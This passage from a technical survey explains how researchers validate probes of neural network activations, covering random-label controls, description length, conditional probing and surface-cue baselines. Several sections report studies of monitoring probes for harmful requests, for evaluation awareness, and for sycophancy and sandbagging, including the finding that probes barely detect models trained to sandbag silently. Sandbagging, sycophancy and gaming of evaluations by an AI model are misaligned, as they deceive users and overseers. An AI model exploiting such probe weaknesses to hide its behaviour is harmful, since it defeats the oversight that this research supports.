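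### Why fewer labels separate trained from untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared recurrent networks trained on several tasks with one with random weights. They probed for parts of speech and for supertags, 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They trained their probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labelled sentences.

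The table gives accuracy in percent. The word-only rule assigns each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data. The language model was trained on 63 million sentences. For each network, the table reports the result from the better of its two recurrent layers.

| Task and share of labels | Word-only rule | Untrained network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
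| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

The untrained network came within about three points of the language model at predicting parts of speech when all the labels were used. With 1% of the labels, it was 20 points behind and did worse than a rule that ignores the sentence.

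Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising. An untrained network mixes the vectors of neighbouring words at random, but the mixture still depends on those words. A probe with enough labels can learn which combinations of words go with which tag. With few labels, most combinations in the test sentences are missing from the training data, so the probe has to rely on whatever grammatical structure the vectors already have.

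To check this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single vector, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The untrained networks did better than every trained one. The language model's vectors gave more accurate tags than the untrained networks' vectors, even though neighbouring words were harder to identify from them, so memorised word combinations cannot explain the language model's lead.

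The same data contain a false negative. One of the trained networks was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input sentence. With all the labels, its first layer scored 92.4% on parts of speech, below the untrained network's 93.7%, which suggests that training didn't help and may have hurt. With 1% of the labels, it scored 81.4% and the untrained network 74.5%. Training had evidently made parts of speech easier to learn, though not by enough to beat the word-only rule.

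A probe can also score about the same on trained and untrained networks because it doesn't measure what training changed. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules. On every chemical property, probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of those on the trained version. For drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Yet only the trained network could generate high-scoring molecules that chemists could make. The paper concludes that this family of probes is insensitive to what training accomplished, which is more careful than concluding that the network learned no chemistry.

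### The second layer of ELMo

Hewitt and Liang found a similar tie between ELMo and a baseline that ran ELMo's trained word vectors through an untrained recurrent network. The baseline lacked only what ELMo had learned about combining words. Selectivity is again accuracy on real tags minus accuracy on random tags.

| Vectors | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
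|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

By accuracy, ELMo's second layer is barely better than the baseline with a linear probe and slightly worse with an MLP. Hewitt and Liang argued that this does not mean the second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech, because probes could reach similar scores using different information. The linear probe got 75.7% of the random tags right on the baseline and 65.2% on the second layer, so words were harder to identify from the second layer. If the second layer's probe could rely less on word identity and still tagged parts of speech as well, it must have used something else, which they took to be grammatical information that ELMo had learned.

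This inference is plausible but indirect. A probe that gets 65% of random tags right can still identify many words, and the control does not show whether the probe did so on the real task.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues interpret the case differently. They agree that the second layer encodes parts of speech, but they attribute the weak result to the probe. They argue that if an MLP does no better on a contextual layer than on a word-level baseline, the researcher needs a stronger probe, not a more selective one. In their view, the linear probe's result shows only that the information is perhaps more accessible in ELMo.

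A stronger probe might not resolve this, however. If the untrained network also preserves the words and their order, an ideal probe would do equally well on both sets of vectors. The tie would be real, but it would not show what ELMo had learned.

### Control functions and impossible gains

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues' alternative to random labels, the control function c, takes a representation R and returns a reduced version, c(R). In their experiments, c identifies the word behind a contextual vector and replaces the vector with one that is the same in every sentence. The gain is the information about the tag T that disappears:

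gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

Here I is mutual information, as before. The true gain is never negative because of the data-processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing a variable cannot add information about any other variable. Anyone who has R can compute c(R), so R allows every prediction that c(R) does.

The researchers tested multilingual BERT on parts of speech in eleven languages. For each representation, they again measured how much uncertainty about the tag remained with the best of 50 probes. Their two reduced representations were fastText and a one-hot code, which labels each word with an arbitrary symbol whose meaning the probe has to learn from scratch. The table gives the results for four languages, in bits.

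| Language | Left by BERT | Left by fastText | Left by one-hot code | Estimated gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |

The estimated gain over fastText was positive in only five of the eleven languages. Since a negative gain is impossible, the negative figures must come from the probes. The uncertainty that a probe leaves is the true remaining uncertainty plus the probe's own error, so

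true gain = estimated gain + error of the probe on R − error of the probe on c(R).

For Turkish, the true gain is at least zero but the estimate is −0.13, so the BERT probe's error must have been at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's. To match fastText, the BERT probe would have had to learn from 37,769 labelled Turkish words both to identify the word each vector stood for and to reproduce the information fastText encodes about that word. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues attribute the negative gains to this difficulty.

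The one-hot column shows the same thing. A one-hot code and a fastText vector both identify the word, so in principle they hold the same information about its tag. Yet the Turkish probe was left with 0.88 bits of uncertainty using one-hot codes and 0.23 using fastText vectors. These estimates mostly measure how easily a probe can learn the task from a given representation.

Control functions may also differ less from control tasks than the dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and gain have very similar estimation errors if both use the probe's loss instead of its accuracy. Belinkov describes the two criteria as almost equivalent in theory and in practice, but the practical evidence is thin. The correlation between selectivity, measured by accuracy, and gain was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish.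 The paper's defence is that accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlate no better with each other.

### From information to ease of extraction

The data-processing inequality is also behind Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues' result that vectors which differ for every sentence hold exactly as much information about a property as the sentence S itself. It applies once to computing the vectors from the sentence and once to recovering the sentence from the vectors:

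I(T; S) ≥ I(T; vectors of S) ≥ I(T; S).

This argument also applies to untrained models. An untrained network that gives different sentences different vectors holds exactly the same information as BERT. The true gain over word identity is how much information the sentence adds about a word's tag beyond the word itself. This is a property of the language, so it would be the same for any such network.

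*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an encrypted document. The encrypted version carries as much information about the document's topic as the readable one, because mutual information doesn't account for the difficulty of breaking the code. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues concluded that probing for the amount of information may not be well grounded, and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded instead that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate.

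A year after the 2020 critique, two of its authors revised the theory. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define information for a learner who has seen only N labelled examples, d_N:

I(R → T | d_N) = H(T | d_N) − H(T | R, d_N).

Each H is the learner's average surprise at the true tags, first without the representation and then with it. Processing can increase this kind of information, since a learner with few examples may do much better with well-organised vectors. The quantity can also be negative. With very little data, the learner overfitted to BERT's vectors and did worse than if it had ignored them and guessed from the overall frequency of each tag. As N grows, the quantity approaches the ordinary mutual information if the learner can represent the true relationship, and the differences between representations disappear. Zhang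 and Bowman had already found this pattern in part, as their untrained networks caught up when the probe received more labels.

### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by the number of bits needed to send the labels. Alice has the vectors x₁ to x_n and their labels y₁ to y_n, while Bob has only the vectors. If both had the same trained probe p, Alice could send the labels at a cost of

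−Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i),

which is small when the probe gives the right labels high probability. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the cost of getting it to him.

In the variational code, Alice pays for the probe's weights directly. The description length is

KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i)],

where α is a distribution over weights that both agreed on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and θ is a set of weights drawn from β. The first term measures how far training moved the weights from the starting assumption, and the second is the average cost of the labels.

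The online code avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

t₁ log₂ K − Σ_j log₂ p_j(block j + 1 | its vectors),

where p_j is the probe trained on the first j blocks. Suppose there are 100 two-way labels, sent in blocks of 10, 40 and 50. With one set of vectors, the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9 after the first block, and each later label costs 0.15 bits. The total is 10 + 6.1 + 7.6, or about 24 bits. With another set, the probe stays at chance until it has seen 50 labels and then does equally well. The total is 10 + 40 + 7.6, or about 58 bits, although the final probes are equally accurate.

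Voita and Titov first applied description length to Hewitt and Liang's control task. On ELMo's layer zero, their MLP was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), presumably because random tags never depend on context. But the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. They tested ten probes of different sizes and depths. By their count, accuracy was higher for the random tags or otherwise misleading in eight cases, while description length was misleading in none.

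They then compared ELMo with a version that kept its word vectors but had random weights above them. On part-of-speech tagging, the first layer scored 97.8% in the trained model and 95.7% in the random one. The online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits, so the random model's code was 53% longer even though its score was only about two percentage points lower. The code for layer zero, which contains only the word vectors, was 462 kilobits, so even random layers made the task much easier by mixing in context.

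Voita and Titov report that their two codes agree, and they mostly do. But the codes disagree on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code was longer for ELMo's trained second layer (56.8 kilobits) than for the random one (54.3), while the online code was shorter for the trained layer (55 kilobits) than for the random one (65).

Description length also doesn't explain why one layer is better than another. The code for parts of speech was longer with ELMo's second layer than with its first. The second layer may have held less information about context, or it may only have made the word itself harder to identify.

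### Giving the probe the baseline as well

Conditional probing separates these two possibilities. The usual method trains one probe on the representation R and another on the baseline B, and subtracts their performance:

Perf(R) − Perf(B).

This penalises R for lacking anything that B contains. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the first probe both sets of vectors, joined end to end, and give the second probe the baseline with zeros in place of the representation:

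Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Now R only has to supply what is missing from B.

Suppose a task has four equally common labels: singular noun, plural noun, singular verb and plural verb. The baseline reveals only whether a word is a noun or a verb, and the representation reveals only whether it is singular or plural.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 1 bit |
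| Representation | 50% | 1 bit |
| Both | 100% | 0 bits |

Subtracting the separate scores gives 50 − 50 = 0, which wrongly suggests that the representation adds nothing. Conditional probing gives 100 − 50 = 50 percentage points, or one bit. A linear probe is enough here because it can combine the evidence from the two halves of its input.

The theory behind the method limits information to what a chosen family of probes V, such as all linear probes, can use. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach,

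H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(y | r)],

and the information that R adds to B is

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

If V contained every possible function, this would be ordinary mutual information, and decrypting a document would add no information. With linear probes, decryption can create usable information, and so can the layers of a language model. In theory, the added information can't be negative, because a probe with both inputs can ignore one of them.

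Hewitt and colleagues returned to ELMo with linear probes and layer zero as the baseline. For fine-grained part-of-speech tags, subtracting the baseline put the first layer 0.20 bits ahead and the second layer 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.21 and 0.20. The second layer had therefore kept nearly all the first layer's contextual information about parts of speech, and most of what it seemed to lose was information the word vectors already supplied. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion more directly than selectivity did. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve contextual layers, part-of-speech information also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend across layers.

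The estimates still contain some error. A probe with both inputs can do at least as well as one with R alone, so the conditional figure should never be lower than the subtracted one. But for sentiment in ELMo's first layer, the conditional figure was 0.17 bits and the subtracted figure was 0.18.

The choice of baseline still matters. Conditioning on layer zero measures what a contextual layer adds to the word, but Voita and Titov's random layers also added a good deal. To show that training was responsible, a researcher could condition on the vectors of an untrained network instead. A conditional score of zero means only that the representation adds nothing usable to the baseline, so an exact copy of the baseline would score zero even if it contained a lot of information about the property.

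*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) builds on conditional probing by choosing the baseline to fit the scientific question, so the baseline need not be another layer of the model. It treats the baseline's score as a floor and adds a ceiling, which is how well the full input can predict the property. A representation that scores 0.1 above the floor has captured everything available if the ceiling is also 0.1 above the floor, but only a fifth of it if the ceiling is 0.5 above.

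## Baselines built from words, length and other surface cues

Random labels cannot reveal whether a probe relies on a cue that correlates with the true label, such as alarming words in harmful prompts, because randomizing the labels removes the correlation. Comparing the model with an untrained copy does not settle whether the probe relies on the cue either, because training may have made the words easier to decode from the activations without making harmfulness decodable.

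To build a surface-cue baseline, the researcher trains a classifier on the same labels and data split as the probe, but gives it only the text's words, its length or a similar feature instead of the model's activations. The classifier's score shows how well that feature alone predicts the labels.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) includes both a shuffled-label control and word-level baselines. Its best probe identified which of ten emotions a description conveyed with 63.6% accuracy, 53 points above a probe trained on shuffled labels (10.6%, where chance is 10%). But the best probe was only 9 points more accurate than a classifier trained only on word counts (54.6%) or a probe on the model's input embeddings (54.5%).

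### How a word baseline works

The usual word baseline turns each text into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. In the common TF-IDF scheme, the number for word w is

count of w in the text × log(N / n_w),

where N is the number of texts and n_w is the number that contain w. Words that occur everywhere, such as "the", get almost no weight. A logistic regression then learns how strongly each word points to one label or the other.

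Naive Bayes is simpler still. It compares how common each word is in the two classes and adds up the evidence as if the words were independent:

score = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ log [P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless)],

with the sum running over the words of the text. Suppose the classes are equally common, "make" is twice as frequent in harmful prompts, "bomb" 50 times as frequent and "bread" a fifth as frequent. The odds that "make bomb" is harmful are then 2 × 50, or 100 to 1, and the odds for "make bread" are 2 × 0.2, or 0.4 to 1. Single words ignore order, so researchers often add n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words such as "how to make".

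*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake news collection, defends crude classifiers that give each word a single weight. Researchers can see which words matter to such a classifier and delete them. If a classifier this limited nearly solves a benchmark, a high score on that benchmark is not evidence of sophisticated inference.

### Harm probes that failed on new prompts

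In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used word baselines to examine probes for harmful requests. They trained support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible, on the last token's activations in the last layer of seven models. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, every probe was at least 98.8% accurate.

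They then tested the probes on three unfamiliar datasets: HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful prompts, and Dolly, which contains only harmless ones. The table gives some of the results in percent. On HarmBench and AdvBench, the share of prompts flagged as harmful is also the accuracy.

| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar datasets | HarmBench prompts flagged | AdvBench prompts flagged | Dolly prompts flagged |
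|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-3-27b-it, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 30.5 | 43.4 | 16.0 |

In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones, so a misplaced threshold alone is unlikely to explain these misses. Sentence form may be partly responsible. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of commands, so a probe could tell them apart by grammar and then mistake HarmBench prompts, which are mostly commands, for harmless ones.

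Wang and colleagues trained Naive Bayes classifiers on the same data to see whether the original task required more than surface patterns. Using single words and word pairs, the classifiers reached accuracies from 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95. Wang and colleagues report this comparison only for familiar datasets. Running Naive Bayes on HarmBench would also have been useful, because if it had missed the same prompts as the probes, the case that both relied on the same cues would be stronger.

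In their next experiment, they had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content in the harmful prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. For example, the Gemma-3-4b-it probe trained with Alpaca had correctly flagged 99.0% of the original AdvBench prompts, but it also flagged about three quarters of the cleaned ones. Alarming words cannot explain these errors, since most of them were gone, and the remaining phrasing was apparently enough for the probes to classify a prompt as harmful.

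When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned prompts, the probes' accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depended on instructional phrasing. That is plausible, but they did not test the probes on harmful prompts rephrased by GPT-4o. If the probes had classified those as harmless too, phrasing would clearly be responsible, whereas continuing to flag them would mean the probes were also detecting some of the harm.

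Alarming words did matter in another test, XSTest, where the probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the safe prompts. Changing the probe or the layer did not help much. Logistic regression and a small MLP also scored only about 23% to 30% on cleaned prompts. Probes on the first layer were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data but failed on AdvBench, as did probes on later layers.

The models may still represent harm despite these results. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, they were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. The study therefore supports a conclusion about these probes and their training data, but extending that conclusion to the models' representations would risk a false negative.

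### What equal scores prove

When a probe and a word classifier perform equally well, the test cannot show whether the probe detects words or the property.

Suppose that the cue and the property agree on a share a of the test items. A probe that perfectly detects only the cue has accuracy a, while a probe that perfectly detects the property has accuracy 1. Only the remaining items, a share of 1 − a, can distinguish the two probes. Wang and colleagues used at most 500 prompts from each dataset and tested on a fifth of them, so they had at most 200 test prompts. If a cue agreed with the label on 98% of these, only four prompts could show whether the probe detects the cue or the property. The cleaned prompts and XSTest were more informative than the Naive Bayes comparison because they consist of cases where the cue and the property disagree.

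A probe's lead over a word-count baseline doesn't show that the activations contain information missing from the text, because the model computes them from that text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For a Gemma model, word counts from the responses gave AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on the paper's two datasets, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. For a Llama model, they gave 0.88 and 0.84, 0.03 to 0.08 below. The paper infers that Llama's activations contain some information that the text does not. But the lead shows only that the probe used something that word counts of the response miss, which could be the meaning, the user's question or merely the order of the words.

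A probe's lead over a text baseline is most convincing when the study explains what the baseline cannot represent. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), probes transferred from one model to another reached 0.97 on sentiment, against 0.83 for a classifier using words and word pairs. The paper attributes the gap to sarcasm and to negation, as in "not bad", where the meaning depends on how words combine. The size of the lead also depends on the test set. Tsatsos's harm probes beat the text baseline by at least 0.15 on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on other prompts.

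### Length, format and timing

A baseline can rule out only the cues it measures. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct distinguishes tests from real use. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features rather than just exploiting spurious correlations.

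Those baselines are too weak to support that conclusion, because benchmarks differ from ordinary conversations in many ways besides length and punctuation. Nguyen and colleagues themselves noticed that prompts classified as tests were often more structured. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied format and genre in a two-by-two design and found that probes mostly responded to the structured format typical of benchmarks and did not generalise across free-form prompts.

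In video data, elapsed time is an obvious surface cue. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) tested whether probes on video question-answering models could detect if the evidence needed for an answer had appeared yet. In one version of the data, all the "not ready" clips came from before the evidence, and a classifier that knew only the elapsed time had an AUROC of 0.950. When the "not ready" clips came from both before and after the evidence, this fell to 0.527, while the probes for seven models still scored between 0.733 and 0.905. Resampling the clips removed the timing cue, so there was no need to estimate its contribution and subtract it.

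Sometimes a surface cue is part of the task. When a video keeps growing, earlier evidence stays available, so later clips are more likely to contain enough evidence to answer the question. On one such benchmark, a baseline using only elapsed time scored 0.956 and the probe scored 0.980. The probe's lead is small, but the baseline's high score left little room for a larger one.

Ben-Ami and colleagues check for such cues before running a model. Their software computes how well each visible feature, such as the number of video segments, predicts the label by itself, and rejects the dataset if

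|AUROC − 0.5|

exceeds a set limit. The absolute value matters because a feature with an AUROC of 0.428 is as informative as one with 0.572. A classifier only has to reverse its direction.

They also warn against relying on a probe of the last token's input embedding, which must score exactly 0.500 because the token is always the same. They write that such a control "cannot fail and should never be offered as evidence on its own". It can reveal a programming error, but it would give the same result whether the main probe detected the evidence or some other feature of the video. The input embeddings of the video itself do vary, so probes on them provide a baseline that the main probe could have failed to beat. Those probes scored between 0.579 and 0.683 on the balanced clips.

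A probe trained on shuffled labels can score above 0.5. In one dataset, the proportion of ready clips differed between sources, and the source could be predicted from the activations. Shuffling labels within groups preserved those differences, and the shuffled control reached 0.578. The real probe's score of 0.827 should therefore be compared with 0.578 rather than 0.5.

The study's strongest test makes it impossible to predict the label from the video alone. The researchers chose two questions about the same video whose evidence appears at different times, and paired each question with both clips, so every clip was ready for one question and not ready for the other. Time, brightness, motion and any other property of the clip must therefore score 0.5, so those scores are not evidence in themselves. The evidence is the probe's AUROC of 0.727, which it could not have reached by ignoring the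 question. Clip properties are sure to score 0.5 only if both uses of a clip stay in the same part of the data. In another experiment, where they could land in different parts, the split created a strong reversed signal, and a probe on the raw visual embeddings scored 0.069.

### When the prompt predicts the behaviour

Researchers often probe for what a model is about to do, and a text baseline can also predict this very well because the prompt influences the behaviour. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied AI agents that ask needless questions. For example, an agent told to send the draft addressed to Sam asks which draft the user means, even though only one is addressed to Sam. Probes predicted whether an agent would ask or act with an AUROC close to 1.0 in all five model families.

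For a Qwen model, a baseline built from the prompt's words, the position of the right item and the number of similar items scored between 0.93 and 0.99. The agents always chose their most likely next token, so the prompt fully determined their behaviour, and a detailed enough description of the prompt could predict it without access to the model.

Zavattari and colleagues therefore base their argument on an intervention rather than on the probe's accuracy. They changed the activations only along the probe's direction, which turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the model. They tested random directions only with a milder procedure, under which those directions changed at most one case in 74, while the probe's direction changed 12% to 20% of cases in four model families and 75% in the fifth. Even with these smaller effects, the experiment provides evidence about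 the model's computation that a classifier of prompts cannot.

### Asking the model instead

Other baselines use the model's output. If the model's stated confidence predicts its errors as well as a probe does, there may be little practical reason to read its activations.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) made this comparison for medical questions. They paired each of 500 exam questions with a right and a wrong answer, then rewrote the pairs in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They prompted four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to classify each answer as medically correct or incorrect. The probe used the activations at the end of the question. A version trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance, with a mean AUROC of 0.488.

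The researchers compared the probes with three measures of the model's confidence. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Self-consistency is the share of three randomly sampled answers that agree with the model's most likely one. The third measure, P(True), is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No",

P(True) = e^(z_Yes) / (e^(z_Yes) + e^(z_No)),

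where z is the score that the model assigns to each word before it turns scores into probabilities.

The probes beat entropy by 13 to 31 AUROC points and self-consistency by 6 to 11. They beat P(True) by only 5 points on Gemma-2-2B and 4 on Gemma-3-4B, tied with it on Llama-3-8B, and were within 1 point of it on Qwen2.5-7B. If the study had used only entropy and self-consistency as baselines, its results would have suggested that activations reveal far more than the model's answers do.

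A tie with P(True) does not cast the same doubt on a probe as a tie with word counts. In most language models, each word's score is a weighted sum of the entries in the final activation vector h:

z_Yes − z_No = (u_Yes − u_No)·h,

where u_Yes and u_No are the model's own weights for the two words. P(True) rises and falls with this difference, so it ranks answers exactly as a linear probe with weights u_Yes − u_No would. The tie is thus compatible with the model representing correctness, and even suggests that it uses this information when it answers. What the tie does undermine is the claim that the probe detects errors the model wouldn't admit to if asked.

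In the video study, the models' confidence in their answers separated ready from unready clips with an AUROC of only 0.514 to 0.651. Adding the probe's score to confidence raised AUROC by 0.088 to 0.397 across the datasets. This shows that the probe contributed information that confidence lacked, and shows it more directly than subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's.

### Removing the evidence from the text

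Researchers can also delete a cue instead of measuring how well it works on its own. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The text sometimes reveals the behaviour, for instance when a system prompt asks for it or the model mentions it in its written reasoning. Filtering out this evidence lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

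They also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models the probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. The sandbagging score is hardly better than guessing, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to catch a model that hides what it is doing.

These drops don't by themselves show that the probes relied on the text, because filtering can also remove what the probes are meant to detect. If the researcher deletes a system prompt that asks for sandbagging and runs the model again, the model may stop sandbagging, and the probe would then correctly detect nothing. If the researcher runs the model on the full text but hides the activations at the revealing tokens from the probe, the behaviour remains. But the model may represent its intention mainly at those tokens, particularly if they are the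 reasoning in which it forms the intention. With either kind of filtering, a working probe can therefore score low, and concluding that it had failed would be a false negative.

Some properties are hard to separate from the text even in principle. A reply that flatters the user, for example, is sycophantic because of its content, so the old label is wrong once the flattery is removed. Researchers can guard against this by relabelling the filtered examples, or at least by checking that the model's behaviour still matches the label.

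Models trained not to mention the behaviour avoid this problem because they still show the behaviour. But the training may have changed how they represent it, so if an old probe fails on such a model, a new probe trained on that model's activations might still succeed.

Deleting words can also add a cue. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. A probe that had lost all useful information would score about 0.5, but reversing these probes' verdicts would give more than 0.90, so the edited harmless and malicious prompts must still have differed systematically. The paper, however, describes the drop as a collapse and as evidence that the probes relied heavily on words. Its other test, in which harmless and malicious prompts share their vocabulary, can't add a cue in this way because it deletes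 nothing.

### How strong the baseline should be

A single baseline can easily be too weak, so Kazei (2026) used four in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. The probes predicted, before a model began its answer, whether it would refuse a question or confidently give a wrong answer. The first baseline used the question's words, and the second used numerical features of the text. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added a category for the question's likely difficulty. Kazei credits the probe only with its lead over the best baseline. That lead was 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama lead was within the variation between data splits.

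Small leads like this one are also biased upwards, because Kazei reports the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be further above their average than the highest of a few. If all the scores were independent, with no real difference between them and a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 29 would beat the best of four by about 2 points on average. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so the true bias is smaller.

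The fourth baseline is not a useful comparison when one of its features is the label being probed. Its categories also record whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ended, so it scored 100% when Kazei probed for that. Kazei left it out of that comparison, where no probe could have beaten it.

Braun uses two controls when probing for whether a model has seen certain texts in training. One is a task with random labels, which can reveal a leak in the procedure. The other is the strongest classifier the researcher can build from superficial differences between the seen and unseen texts. This classifier combines the average input embedding, sequences of three to five characters, simple statistics such as length and the share of digits, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text.

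Adding features weakened this baseline and led to more false positives. In simulations without any memorisation, Braun increased the number of features from 96 to 1,200 and kept the number of texts the same. The baseline's accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 because it had many more weights to fit with the same amount of data. This widened the probe's lead, and the share of simulations with a false positive for memorisation rose from 3% to 99%.

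Braun's solution was to compare layers with one another. If A_l is the probe's accuracy at layer l, B is the baseline's accuracy and the weights w_l add up to zero, then

Σ w_l (A_l − B) = Σ w_l A_l,

so the baseline drops out. The test now asks whether the two sets of texts become easier to separate at some depths. Superficial differences can also vary with depth, and Braun estimated that effect by splitting texts the model had not seen into two groups. In real models, these estimates turned out to be very unstable. Taking their uncertainty into account raised the study's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun reported no contamination.

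Using the text classifier to screen the data is often simpler. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, tried nine classifiers that had no access to the model. Even the best averaged only 0.52 to 0.53 across tasks, so the kinds of surface differences they detect could not help a detector much. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) set its limits before scoring anything. Six comparisons failed because a text classifier reached about 0.95, while those that drew both groups of texts from the same source scored between 0.48 and 0.54. A stricter version requires the whole confidence interval to lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so that a noisy sample can't pass merely because it is too small to reveal a cue.

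The baseline also needs enough labels, because a word classifier has to learn the meaning of each word from them. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word baseline for toxic language scored 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. Giving the probe and the baseline the same 500 labels is a fair way to compare how well they work with little data. But a test of whether words could explain the probe's score should give the baseline as many labels as it can use.

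A text baseline can be too strong when the property depends only on the text, such as whether a prompt is harmful or a review is favourable. A large language model trained to classify the text could match or beat any probe, because activations cannot contain information about the label that the full input lacks. Subtracting its score from the probe's would then leave nothing, even if the probed model represented the property perfectly. A useful baseline can compute the suspected cue but not the property. Word counts work for negated sentiment because they include "not" and "bad" but not how the two combine.

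For a property that depends on the model's history, the baseline can be a much stronger classifier. If one of two similar sets of texts was chosen at random for a model's training data, no classifier of any size could use the text alone to identify the chosen set better than chance.

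## Controls that keep the text and change the rule

A text baseline cannot help much when the text contains everything needed to work out the property. For example, a program's commands and starting conditions determine every state it passes through, so a probe for those states can succeed for either of two reasons. The model may have represented each state as it processed the program, or it may have only recorded the commands, which the probe then learned to execute.

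Random labels can't show which of these happened, because even a probe that executed the programs itself would predict random labels badly and so have high selectivity. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) therefore keeps the programs and the activations the same and changes what the commands mean.

### A robot and its unseen states

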